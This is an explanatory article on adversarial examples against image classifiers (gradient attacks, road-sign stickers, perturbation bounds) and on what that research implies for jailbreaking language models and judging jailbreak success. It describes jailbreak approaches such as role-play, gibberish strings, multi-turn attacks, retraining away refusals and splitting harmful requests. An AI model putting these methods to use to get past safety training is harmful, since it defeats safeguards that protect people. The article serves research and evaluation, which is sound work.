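# Adversarial examples in image classifiers, and what they taught about jailbreaks of language models

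## What an adversarial example is and how it was found

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has chosen to make a machine-learning model make a mistake. In the classic case, the attacker alters a photograph so slightly that a person would still give it the same label, but the model gives it a different one, often with high confidence. Researchers at Google, New York University and two other institutions named the phenomenon in 2013. Adversarial examples matter for security because classifiers filter email, detect malware and help steer cars. They are also puzzling because the networks that mislabel them label ordinary new photographs very well.

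Much of the vocabulary researchers now use to discuss jailbreaks, the inputs that lead a language model to produce what its safety training taught it to refuse, comes from work on images. It is less clear how much of what researchers learned from that work also applies to language models. An attacker can make a pixel very slightly brighter but can't make a similarly small change to a word, and only some of the findings on images depend on that difference.

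### Classifiers and their gradients

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to labels. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, one brightness for each pixel. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide by 255 to scale them to between 0 and 1. In a neural network, the numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function. The network outputs one probability for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest probability.

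Training sets the network's weights by reducing a loss, a number that is small when the network gives the right label a high probability and large when it does not. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the right label. It is about 0.01 if that probability is 99%, and about 4.6 if it is 1%. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ depends on all the weights $\theta$, the image $x$ and its right label $y$. The training algorithm computes the gradient of $L$ with respect to $\theta$, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It then changes each weight by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many images until the loss is low.

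An attacker holds $\theta$ fixed and takes the gradient with respect to $x$. This gradient, $\nabla_x L$, has one entry for each pixel value, giving how fast the loss rises as that value rises. In training, backpropagation computes the gradient used to change the model and lower the loss. It can also compute $\nabla_x L$ with about the same amount of computation, and the attacker uses the result to change the picture and raise the loss. To compute $\nabla_x L$ directly, the attacker needs the weights, which is called white-box access. Someone who can only send inputs and look at outputs has black-box access and must use another method.

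Most of the experiments use three public datasets.

| Dataset | Images | Numbers per image | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 28 × 28, greyscale | 784 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 |
| ImageNet | photographs of many sizes, commonly cropped to 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 1,000 |

### Two discoveries in 2013

Attacks on trained classifiers are older than deep networks. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace them to 2004, when researchers showed that a few carefully chosen changes of wording could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping the message readable. They complain, with some justification, that later papers date the field from the attacks on deep networks.

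Those attacks did bring something new, which was how small the changes could be. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from an assumption that nobody had much reason to doubt: if a network labels an image correctly, it will also label correctly any image extremely close to it. They went looking for exceptions. For an image $x$ with values between 0 and 1, and some wrong label $l$, they asked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the classifier $f$ answer $l$:

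$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $m$ is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. The l-2 norm $\|r\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance in $m$ dimensions. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they replaced the requirement $f(x+r)=l$ with a penalty. They minimised $c\,|r| + L(\theta, x+r, l)$ with a standard optimiser and searched over the constant $c$ for a solution that produced the wrong label with little change to the image.

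The attack worked on every network and image the researchers tried. On MNIST they attacked six models, from linear classifiers to networks with two hidden layers, and measured the size of each change as a root-mean-square average over the pixels. One network with two hidden layers of 100 units each misclassified only 1.64% of unaltered test images. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale where the difference between black and white is 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Keeping a linear classifier's weights very small raised the necessary change to 0.14, but that classifier already misclassified a fifth of the unaltered test images.

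The best-known result came from AlexNet, the ImageNet network that had set off the deep-learning boom a year earlier. Szegedy and colleagues printed photographs that AlexNet had labelled correctly next to altered copies, all of which it labelled "ostrich". They picked the photographs at random and did no selection afterwards. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps of brightness. Some of the altered images also raised the error of networks trained on entirely different images, so the failures were not just accidents of one training run.

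A second group, working in computer security, had developed much the same method. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) considered an adversary who wants a detector to pass a malicious file as harmless. Their paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, appeared at a conference in 2013 and went online later. The detector computes a score $g(x)$ and labels the file malicious if the score is positive. The attacker lowers the score by gradient descent while staying within a distance $d_{\max}$ of the original file. If a step goes too far, the algorithm projects the point back onto the edge of the permitted region. They tested the attack on support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes by the widest margin they can, and on neural networks with one hidden layer.

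They illustrated the attack on a linear SVM that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack could change the image's brightness by a total of 5,000 levels across 784 pixels, an average of about six levels per pixel. It turned a 3 into an image that the SVM classified as a 7 but that only weakly resembled one. For a more serious test, they attacked a detector of malicious PDF files that counts how often certain keywords occur. Deleting content tends to break a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords. Adding five to ten almost always got a file past the detector when it was a linear SVM.

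The neural networks in the PDF experiment looked much harder to evade. Their score was almost flat far from the boundary between the two classes, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the file toward known harmless ones, the search resumed and evasion rose. A gradient attack may therefore fail because the gradient is too small to follow, even when adversarial examples exist.

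Their altered files did not have to look unchanged, because a malicious PDF with ten extra keywords only has to keep working. Attacks on photographs introduced changes that people could not see, which made the finding famous.

### One step, then many

The optimiser that Szegedy's group used was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method:

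$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry of the gradient, $+1$ or $-1$, so every pixel value moves by exactly $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The natural measure of the change's size is the l-infinity norm, $\|x'-x\|_\infty$, which is the largest change to any one value. Under the bound $\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, an attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than $\epsilon$. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no permitted change would raise it more than this one. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that networks are close enough to linear for the method to work.

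They measured size this way because an 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier shouldn't respond to them. In their best-known picture, $\epsilon$ is 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of the image file after the network rescales it. The change turns the answer of GoogLeNet, a 2014 ImageNet model, from "panda" to "gibbon". Later surveys, including *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), reprint the picture.

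High error rates across whole test sets required larger changes. At $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, a simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A stronger network, of a type called maxout, got 89.4% wrong and on average put 97.6% probability on its mistaken answers. This $\epsilon$ is a quarter of the way from black to white, which is plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the choice on the grounds that an MNIST pixel is effectively either ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. That is a fair defence, but it means that only some adversarial examples are imperceptible, although a person would still give all of the classic ones the same label. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network reached 87.15% error at $\epsilon = 0.1$, but that $\epsilon$ applies to pixel values after preprocessing, so it is not a tenth of the brightness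 range.

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) stress that the one-step method's inventors designed it to be fast, not to find the smallest change. A single step is a crude search because the gradient at $x$ describes the loss near $x$ and may be a poor guide by the end of a long step. Measurements on ImageNet by Kurakin and colleagues fit this. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), they found that the one-step attack produced error rates of about 63% to 69% for $\epsilon$ from 2 to 32 brightness levels, so a bound sixteen times as wide barely helped the attacker.

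The remedy is to take small steps and compute a fresh gradient each time. Kurakin's group did this first for the sign method, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack on images under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

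Here $S$ is the set of permitted changes, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{x+S}$ is the projection, which maps a point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. (The word "descent" comes from optimisation, but the attack increases the loss.) With an l-infinity bound, the projection only requires clipping each pixel value separately. The search begins at a random point within the bound. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set the bound at 8 brightness levels and the step at 2, and their hardest test took 20 steps.

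Here is one such step on four pixel values, a few steps into an attack with a bound of 8/255. The numbers are invented and are given in brightness levels from 0 to 255.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C | Pixel D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 120 | 200 | 252 | 3 |
| Permitted range | 112–128 | 192–208 | 244–255 | 0–11 |
| Value before the step | 127 | 196 | 254 | 5 |
| Gradient of the loss | +0.03 | −0.0004 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
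| After moving 2 levels by sign | 129 | 194 | 256 | 3 |
| After projection | 128 | 194 | 255 | 3 |

Pixel A goes past the 8-level bound, so it is set back to 128. Pixel C would reach 256, which is within 8 levels of its original value, but it stops at 255 because that is the maximum brightness an image file can hold. Pixel B's gradient is seventy-five times weaker than pixel A's, but pixel B still moves the full two levels because the step uses only the gradient's sign. Pixel D returns to its original value, which happens when the gradient changes sign between steps. The total change is now +8, −6, +3 and 0. Its l-infinity norm is 8 levels, and its l-2 norm is $\sqrt{64+36+9+0}$, or about 10.4. The next step computes a new gradient at the new point.

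This procedure isn't guaranteed to find the highest loss within the bound, because the loss surface has many separate peaks. Mądry's group tested how much that matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images per dataset. The runs ended far apart but at very similar loss values, with no outliers. The group conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they granted that an isolated higher peak could exist where such searches don't reach.

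### Worst-case error, and why random noise is mostly harmless

Machine learning ordinarily judges a model by its average error on data like the training data. Adversarial examples call for a different quantity. In the notation of Mądry and colleagues, with $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over images and their labels, the two are

$$\text{average: } \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{worst case: } \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

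The worst-case error is still an average over images, but for each image it counts the highest loss that any permitted change $\delta$ can produce, however rare that change would be in nature. The corresponding percentages are clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly, and robust accuracy, the share that it still labels correctly after a stated attack within a stated bound. The two can differ greatly. An ordinary MNIST network in the same paper had 99.2% clean accuracy but 6.4% accuracy under the one-step attack at $\epsilon = 0.3$.

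An attack may not find the worst change to an image, so the robust accuracy measured with it is an upper limit on the true value. A better attack can lower the measured figure.

Stray disturbances, such as sensor noise, hardly ever produce the changes that fool a network, which makes the gap between the average and the worst case matter more. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on three small MNIST networks whose error on clean test images was 2.0% to 2.1%. Adversarial changes with an average size of about 0.06 per pixel produced 100% error in the network that each set was designed for, while random Gaussian noise of the same size produced 2.2% to 2.6% error. In another demonstration, accuracy was still 51% under noise so heavy that the digits were barely legible.

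A short calculation explains this. If the loss is roughly linear within the bound, a change $\delta$ raises it by about $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel value $i$. An attacker who changes every pixel value by $\epsilon$, matching the sign of its gradient, makes every term positive and raises the loss by about $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. If the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel, leaving a total typically of size $\epsilon \sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$. When the $g_i$ are of similar magnitude, the attacker's total is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. This factor is 28 for MNIST, about 55 for CIFAR-10 and about 390 for an ImageNet crop.

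Real networks are only approximately linear, but the square-root factor also appears in more careful analyses. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) reports theoretical results for linear classifiers and more general ones. In these results, the random noise needed to change a label is larger than the adversarial change by a factor that grows as $\sqrt{n}$, with both measured in the $\ell_2$ norm. Experiments on state-of-the-art image networks agreed with these predictions.

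Training on random noise therefore prepares a network poorly for an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on images of digits with random noise of the full permitted size added to every pixel. When attacked with the fast gradient sign method, these networks had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89.4% for the same type of network trained without noise.

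### Language models and jailbreaks

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of a hundred thousand entries or more. The model has a vector for each token, called an embedding, and these vectors pass through its layers much as pixel values pass through an image network. The model outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary being the next one, and the system picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, again with the cross-entropy loss. At that stage it will continue almost anything, including a request for help with a crime. They then train it further on example conversations and on judgments of its answers, which makes it more likely to answer ordinary requests helpfully and to refuse harmful ones.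 This refusal is a tendency stored in the same weights as the rest of the model's behavior. Like a classifier's accuracy, it holds on inputs that resemble the training data and may fail on others. A jailbreak is an input on which it fails, so that the model produces what it was trained to refuse. As with an image classifier, the attacker leaves the weights fixed and searches for an input, in this case one that makes a forbidden answer likely. An attacker with white-box access can also compute a gradient with respect to the embeddings, but a small step away from one token's embedding usually gives a vector that matches no token and so can't be sent as text.

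## The perturbation bound, and why jailbreaks have none

The bound $\epsilon$ lets researchers score attacks without looking at the altered images. An attack on a classifier succeeds if the model gives the wrong label, so scoring it requires knowing the right one, and nobody can inspect millions of altered images by eye. Researchers therefore assume that any image within $\epsilon$ of a labelled photograph keeps the photograph's label. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this label propagation. A program can then compare the model's answer with the photograph's label. With a bound of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, so one human label covers up to $17^{3072}$ images, a number with about 3,780 digits.

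The assumption is safe only while $\epsilon$ is small. On CIFAR-10, according to *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), attacked images look much like the originals at 8/255, but at 32/255 the changes are visible and often alter what the picture shows. The bound also excludes many changes that a person would hardly notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is a large change in any of the usual norms, because nearly every pixel takes on its neighbour's value. Of two images at the same l-2 distance from an original, one can look almost identical to it and the other badly damaged. A small bound therefore marks out a region where the label is almost certainly unchanged, but it is a poor measure of what people can see.

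Classifiers also fail in ways that involve no bound. Random corruption, such as sensor noise, has no attacker behind it, though *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Gilmer et al., 2019) argues from experiments and theory that errors on noisy images and adversarial errors are two forms of one phenomenon. Under distribution shift, the images a model receives in use come from a different source than its training images, such as another hospital's scanner. Nobody chose those images to cause errors, and there is no original to compare them with. When an attacker puts stickers on a stop sign, people can still read the sign, but they can also see the tampering. The sign is an adversarial example in the broad sense, and it lies far outside a bound of 8/255.

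### Do real attackers need small changes?

Gilmer and his co-authors, most of them at Google, accepted that small perturbations were scientifically interesting, but objected to the claim, common in papers on defences, that resisting them made systems more secure. They classified attackers by what each would be free to submit to a real system.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that no person could detect | None found |
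| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match, altered to get past copyright detection |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Any input that carries a required payload | Spam, or malware that still has to run |
| Any input at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

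The top row is the closest match to the standard research problem, and Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find a real product or service that fits it. People watching a pirated boxing match are on the attacker's side and will accept a cropped picture. Spammers make their images from scratch, so there is no original they need to resemble.

The usual motivating example was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. An attacker who wants the car to crash can instead knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Wind also knocks signs over, so the car's designers must handle missing signs anyway.

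They also described the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences lower clean accuracy, which makes this attack easier. Ian Goodfellow, who had helped start the work on small perturbations, co-wrote the critique but recorded his disagreement on this point. He thought the number of errors a model makes matters less for security than whether an attacker can easily find them, repeat them and reuse them against other models. He wanted researchers to weigh clean accuracy against robustness according to how often they expect an attacker to be present. In a comparison reproduced in the paper, the undefended model was a better choice than one defence from that period if attackers using the specified method were present less than 7.1% of the time.

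Mądry's group had trained a network to resist attacks on MNIST, and no one had yet broken it within its bound of 0.3, despite many attempts. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the bound and changed only background pixels, those more than two steps from any bright stroke of the digit. The digits stayed legible, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a random line across the image also caused errors, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of the network. A larger $\epsilon$ would not have helped the defender, because a bound wide enough to include these images would also include images of other digits.

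### Printed photographs and road signs

Physical attacks test the criticism in practice, since an attacker who works through a camera can't set pixel values directly. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (*Adversarial examples in the physical world*, 2016) altered ImageNet photographs digitally to fool Inception v3, printed them on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone under normal indoor lighting, and gave the cropped results to the same network. Each test used 102 randomly chosen images. They compared the one-step sign attack with an iterative attack that steers toward the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The table gives the share of images that the network labelled correctly, with bounds in brightness levels out of 255.

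| Attack and bound | Attacked, digital file | Attacked, photographed | Unaltered, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| One step, 2 | 35.3% | 54.5% | 65.7% |
| Least likely class, 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| Least likely class, 8 | 0.0% | 69.6% | 76.5% |

The one-step attack at 16 levels was just as effective after the images were printed and photographed. The iterative attack was far stronger on the digital files but had almost no effect after printing and photographing. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative attack relies on subtler patterns, which this process destroys. They did not adapt their attacks to the printer or the camera, so their figures are a minimum for what an attacker could achieve.

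*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes a later version of the attack that accounts for printing by computing its loss from the network's output on the photographed image. At bounds from 2 to 16 levels, it often reduced accuracy to zero, whereas attacks computed only on the digital file failed once printed. The test used only six images, but it suggests that very small changes can survive printing if the attacker plans for it.

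Someone attacking a road sign can't alter the scenery behind it, and the camera sees the sign from changing distances and angles. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) searched for a single pattern that worked across many photographs of a stop sign. They confined it to a few patches on the sign's face and penalised colours that printers reproduce badly. This produced black and white stickers meant to pass for graffiti. The researchers photographed the stickered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away, then filmed it from a car approaching from about 250 feet at up to 20 miles an hour. A classifier trained on American signs classified it as "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 positions and in 84.8% of the sampled video frames. A second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, classified its stop sign as "Speed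 Limit 80" in 80% of the stationary photographs and 87.5% of the frames. Stickers shaped like the words "LOVE" and "HATE" fooled the first classifier from 10 of the 15 positions.

The researchers had cropped every image to the sign by hand before classifying it. With looser, partly random crops, the rates for the intended wrong answer fell to about 70% and 60%. A car needs a detector, which finds the sign in the whole scene, and a 2017 reply stated its finding in its title, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Eykholt and colleagues then modified their attack and reported that it fooled a detector.

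Results on commercial systems are also mixed. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims consistent success against a production car's sign recognition in real driving. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), the first large-scale test of such systems, found that published attacks could succeed every time against certain functions of some systems but did much worse overall than academic results had suggested. One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly memorise signs by location, so fooling them on single frames may not be enough.

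Stickers still fooled research classifiers in 2026. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers covered about 19% of a real speed-limit sign with two printed bars and photographed it from four distances. Four ordinary networks read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases. With the researchers' defence, the same networks read it correctly in 12 of 16. The sample is small, and nobody designed the stickers to fool the defended networks.

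The stickers were plainly visible, and the attack depended on people taking them for vandalism, but subtler changes also worked from a moving car. Eykholt and colleagues printed a poster of a stop sign with subtle changes only to the sign's face, and the first classifier read it as "Speed Limit 45" in every sampled frame. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* describes changes tailored to speed-limit signs so that people would notice them less. Attackers on the road can therefore sometimes succeed with subtle changes, but nothing requires them to be subtle, as Gilmer's group had pointed out.

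### A necessary test

The usual reply is that resistance to small changes is necessary for security but not sufficient. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defences against bounded attacks, describes its own test this way. Resistance is necessary because if a small set of permitted changes $S$ is contained in a larger set $S'$, an attacker allowed $S'$ can still make every change in $S$, so robust accuracy can't be higher under $S'$ than under $S$.

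That holds only if the small changes are among the attacker's options. An attacker who uploads an image file can adjust every pixel value by a few levels, but one who only has stickers can't. Nor does it follow that work on the easy test will help with the hard one. Goodfellow and his co-authors had introduced the bounded problem as a toy, hoping that its solutions would generalise. Gilmer and colleagues report that by 2018 the best defences were trained directly on the measure itself and didn't seem to carry over to other kinds of attack. Even on the toy problem, *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) describes progress in RobustBench as having plateaued well short of full robustness.

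The best argument for the bound is that it lets other people prove a defence wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) says that every defence should have a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because without one no experiment can contradict the claim that the defence works. Under a bound of 8/255, anyone can contradict that claim by finding a permitted change that produces a wrong label, without having to argue about whether the example counts.

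### Why the argument for a bound fails for jailbreaks

Four researchers at Anthropic and ETH Zurich, two of whom had spent years breaking defences for image classifiers, argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2026) that work on language models has lost this advantage. They start with the purpose of the bound. A classifier's right answer depends on its input. If an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog and the model answers "dog", the model is correct, so the rules have to keep the attacker's image close to the original.

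A jailbreak has no such dependence, because developers never want a model to produce instructions for a bomb, whatever the input. It therefore doesn't matter how far the attacker's text is from an original request, and a limit on that distance would only exclude harmful attacks. Attackers have used role-play, strings of gibberish, very long inputs and conversations of many turns. Some retrain the model or delete parts of it. Retraining would be a pointless attack on an image classifier, since anyone can make a classifier inaccurate by training it badly, but it can help someone who wants forbidden instructions and doesn't care whether the model can still do anything else.

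Jailbreaks lack a perturbation bound because the right output doesn't depend on what the attacker started with, not because text is discrete. A researcher can limit how many words an attacker changes in a film review, and for a classifier that sorts reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones, that limit works much like $\epsilon$. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can be jailbroken through an image whose pixels vary almost continuously. A bound of 8/255 on that image would be easy to state but arbitrary, because the attacker could upload any other picture.

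The premise that a forbidden output stays forbidden whatever the input is strongest for something like a working weapon design. It is weaker for a sample phishing email, which could be used for staff training or for fraud. Rando's group describe another awkward case, in which a user pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it. The output is harmful, but the attack reveals no new weakness. Researchers therefore still need rules about which inputs count, and they have not agreed on any.

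A misclassification is a mismatch between two labels, but "harmful" output has no formal definition. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out that no definition could be valid everywhere, since norms and laws differ between communities. For example, AdvBench, a widely used set of test requests, includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. Beyer and colleagues propose testing whether a model departs from what its developer intended, using only requests that nearly all developers would want refused. That makes comparisons fairer, but someone still has to read the answer and decide whether it departs from the developer's intent.

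### Who decides that a jailbreak worked

Early experiments searched the model's reply for set phrases. Researchers now usually ask a second language model, the judge, whether the reply is harmful. Rando and colleagues call this circular, because nobody can write down what harm is and researchers leave the definition to the same kind of model they are testing. They point out that many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even if its content is useless, and that an attacker can fool the judge as well as the model being tested. They add that if a developer filters outputs with something similar to the judge, both can miss the same harmful answers, and the defence can still score almost perfectly. Human review doesn't fully solve these problems, because someone without expertise can't tell whether instructions for a weapon would work.

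Judges disagree in practice. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn jailbreaks, reports attack success rates from two recently published judges, whose figures differed by about 30% on two of the models tested. Another judge had a low false alarm rate but agreed poorly with human reviewers on some models.

False alarms matter most when a model is hard to attack. Suppose that 2% of attempts really succeed, and that the judge recognises 90% of the real successes but also flags 10% of the failures. These numbers are invented. The measured success rate is

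$$0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.10 = 0.116$$

or 11.6%, almost six times the true rate. If a better defence then halved the true rate to 1%, the measured rate would fall only to 10.8%.

Small test sets add more noise, since the common ones contain only 100 to 500 requests. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if 75 of 150 attempts succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, without accounting for the judge's mistakes. They also ran one automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while varying details that papers often leave out, such as numerical precision and the template that wraps the user's text, and the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. It fell to 47% when they removed the system message, the standing instructions placed before a conversation.

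### Two specifications compared

Writing out both attacks in full shows the difference. The left column below describes a standard white-box test on CIFAR-10, and the right column describes a typical jailbreak test.

| Entry | CIFAR-10 image | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A test photograph labelled "ship" | A request from a list that researchers compiled |
| Attacker's goal | Any answer other than "ship" | A harmful answer to the request; **no formal definition** |
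| Attacker's knowledge | All weights and gradients | Stated for open models; for commercial ones, the developer may change the system without notice |
| Permitted inputs | Every pixel value within 8/255 of the original | Any text of any length, often over many turns; **no bound** |
| Test of success | The program compares two labels | A judge's opinion; **no agreed test** |
| Score | Robust accuracy on the 10,000 test images | Attack success rate, which depends on the requests, the judge and the number of attempts |

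A researcher can specify what a jailbreaker knows about the model by choosing an open model and naming the version. The attacker's goal, the permitted inputs and the test of success remain unspecified or arbitrary, whereas defining them for image attacks allowed a program to score the results. Gilmer and colleagues' scheme would place the jailbreaker among attackers who can submit anything. Research on language models has therefore adopted the realistic attacker they asked for, but this leaves it without a clear way to measure progress. The lack of a precise goal also makes strong attacks harder to find automatically, and searching over text is already difficult.

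### Objections

Rando's group discuss four objections to their argument. One is that the field has matured, since researchers always knew that the bounded problem was a stand-in and have now moved on to the real one. The group accept that working without a bound may be a choice. Researchers could set artificial limits for text, such as a prefix of fixed length, but have mostly preferred not to.

Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images. A classifier has to answer "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs. One approach is to detect patterns inside the model that precede a forbidden answer and block them. The group replies that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Researchers also tried to detect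 adversarial images from a network's internal patterns, but later attacks got past the detectors.

Developers might answer that they don't need a guarantee, and that filters, monitoring and some secrecy can make failures rare enough. The group agree that these layers protect users but object that they make the whole system harder for outsiders to test. The last objection is that newer models are plainly harder to jailbreak. The group think this is probably true of average attempts, but they see little improvement against the most determined attacker, and a rare success does more harm as models become more capable. This is their strongest reply, but if worst-case robustness can't be measured reliably, nobody can show that it hasn't improved, so the argument doesn't fully support the title of their paper.

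They recommend that researchers say whether a paper is about security or science. Showing that a deployed model gives dangerous answers is useful even without a definition of danger. For scientific work, they want narrow, formal problems like the bounded perturbation problem. Restricting the attack to a fixed-length prefix would limit the input, but researchers would still need a way to test the output. They can require only that the reply begin with a stock phrase of agreement, which a program can check. Several automated attacks do this, but the rest of the reply may still be harmless.

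## High-dimensional inputs as an explanation

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and an attacker can change every one of them slightly. One explanation of adversarial examples is that a classifier adds up the effects of these changes, so that thousands of changes too small to see produce one large change in its output. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that this happens because the networks are too linear. A year earlier, Szegedy and colleagues had suspected the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. They compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which a random draw almost never hits but which lie arbitrarily close to every other number.

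### Many small changes to one score

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results to get a score, $s = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Suppose it answers "cat" when the score is positive and "dog" when it is negative. The weights are the gradient of the score, so the fast gradient sign method moves every value of a cat picture by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight and changes the score by

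$$\Delta s = -\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = -\epsilon\, m\, n$$

Here $n$ is the number of values and $m$ is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. The bound on each value does not depend on $n$, but the total shift grows in proportion to $n$.

For a CIFAR-10 image with an average weight magnitude of 0.05 (an invented figure) and a bound of 8/255, the shift is $\frac{8}{255} \times 0.05 \times 3072$, or about 4.8. If the signs were random and all the weights were equal in size, the changes would mostly cancel, and the shift would have a standard deviation of about 0.09.

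Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, converts the score $s$ into the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. A picture with a 99% probability of being a cat has a score of 4.6. The aligned change lowers the score to about −0.2 and the probability to 44%, so the classification becomes "dog". A random change of the same size typically leaves the probability between 98.9% and 99.1%.

Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside a picture. A linear model responds only to the part of an image that lines up with its weights, even when the rest of the image is much stronger. They trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack at $\epsilon = 0.25$ raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

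The direction of a perturbation matters just as much for deep networks. In *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and Lee (2022) moved every value in 200 ImageNet photographs up or down by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they chose the signs at random, the decisions of four test networks did not change. When they took the signs from attacks averaged over 270 other networks, the test networks' average accuracy fell from 81.8% to 13.2%.

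### Does a bigger image make it worse?

Whether a shift of 4.8 is large depends on the size of the classifier's ordinary scores. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) points out that if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the image grows, the ordinary score grows in proportion to $n$, as the shift does, so the ratio between them stays the same.

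They tested this by enlarging the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of values by about 50, and adding a little noise to both versions. A linear SVM had a 2.7% error rate at both sizes. To make it misclassify 99% of the digits, they needed changes with an l-2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both work out to a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the larger images were no easier to attack.

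They also built a classification problem with 10,000 values per image and no adversarial examples. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black for one class and white for the other. A linear SVM learned to ignore the noise and give every value in the right half equal weight. Pushing an image to the boundary between the classes turned its right half grey, and pushing it further produced a real member of the other class. High dimension and linearity are therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples.

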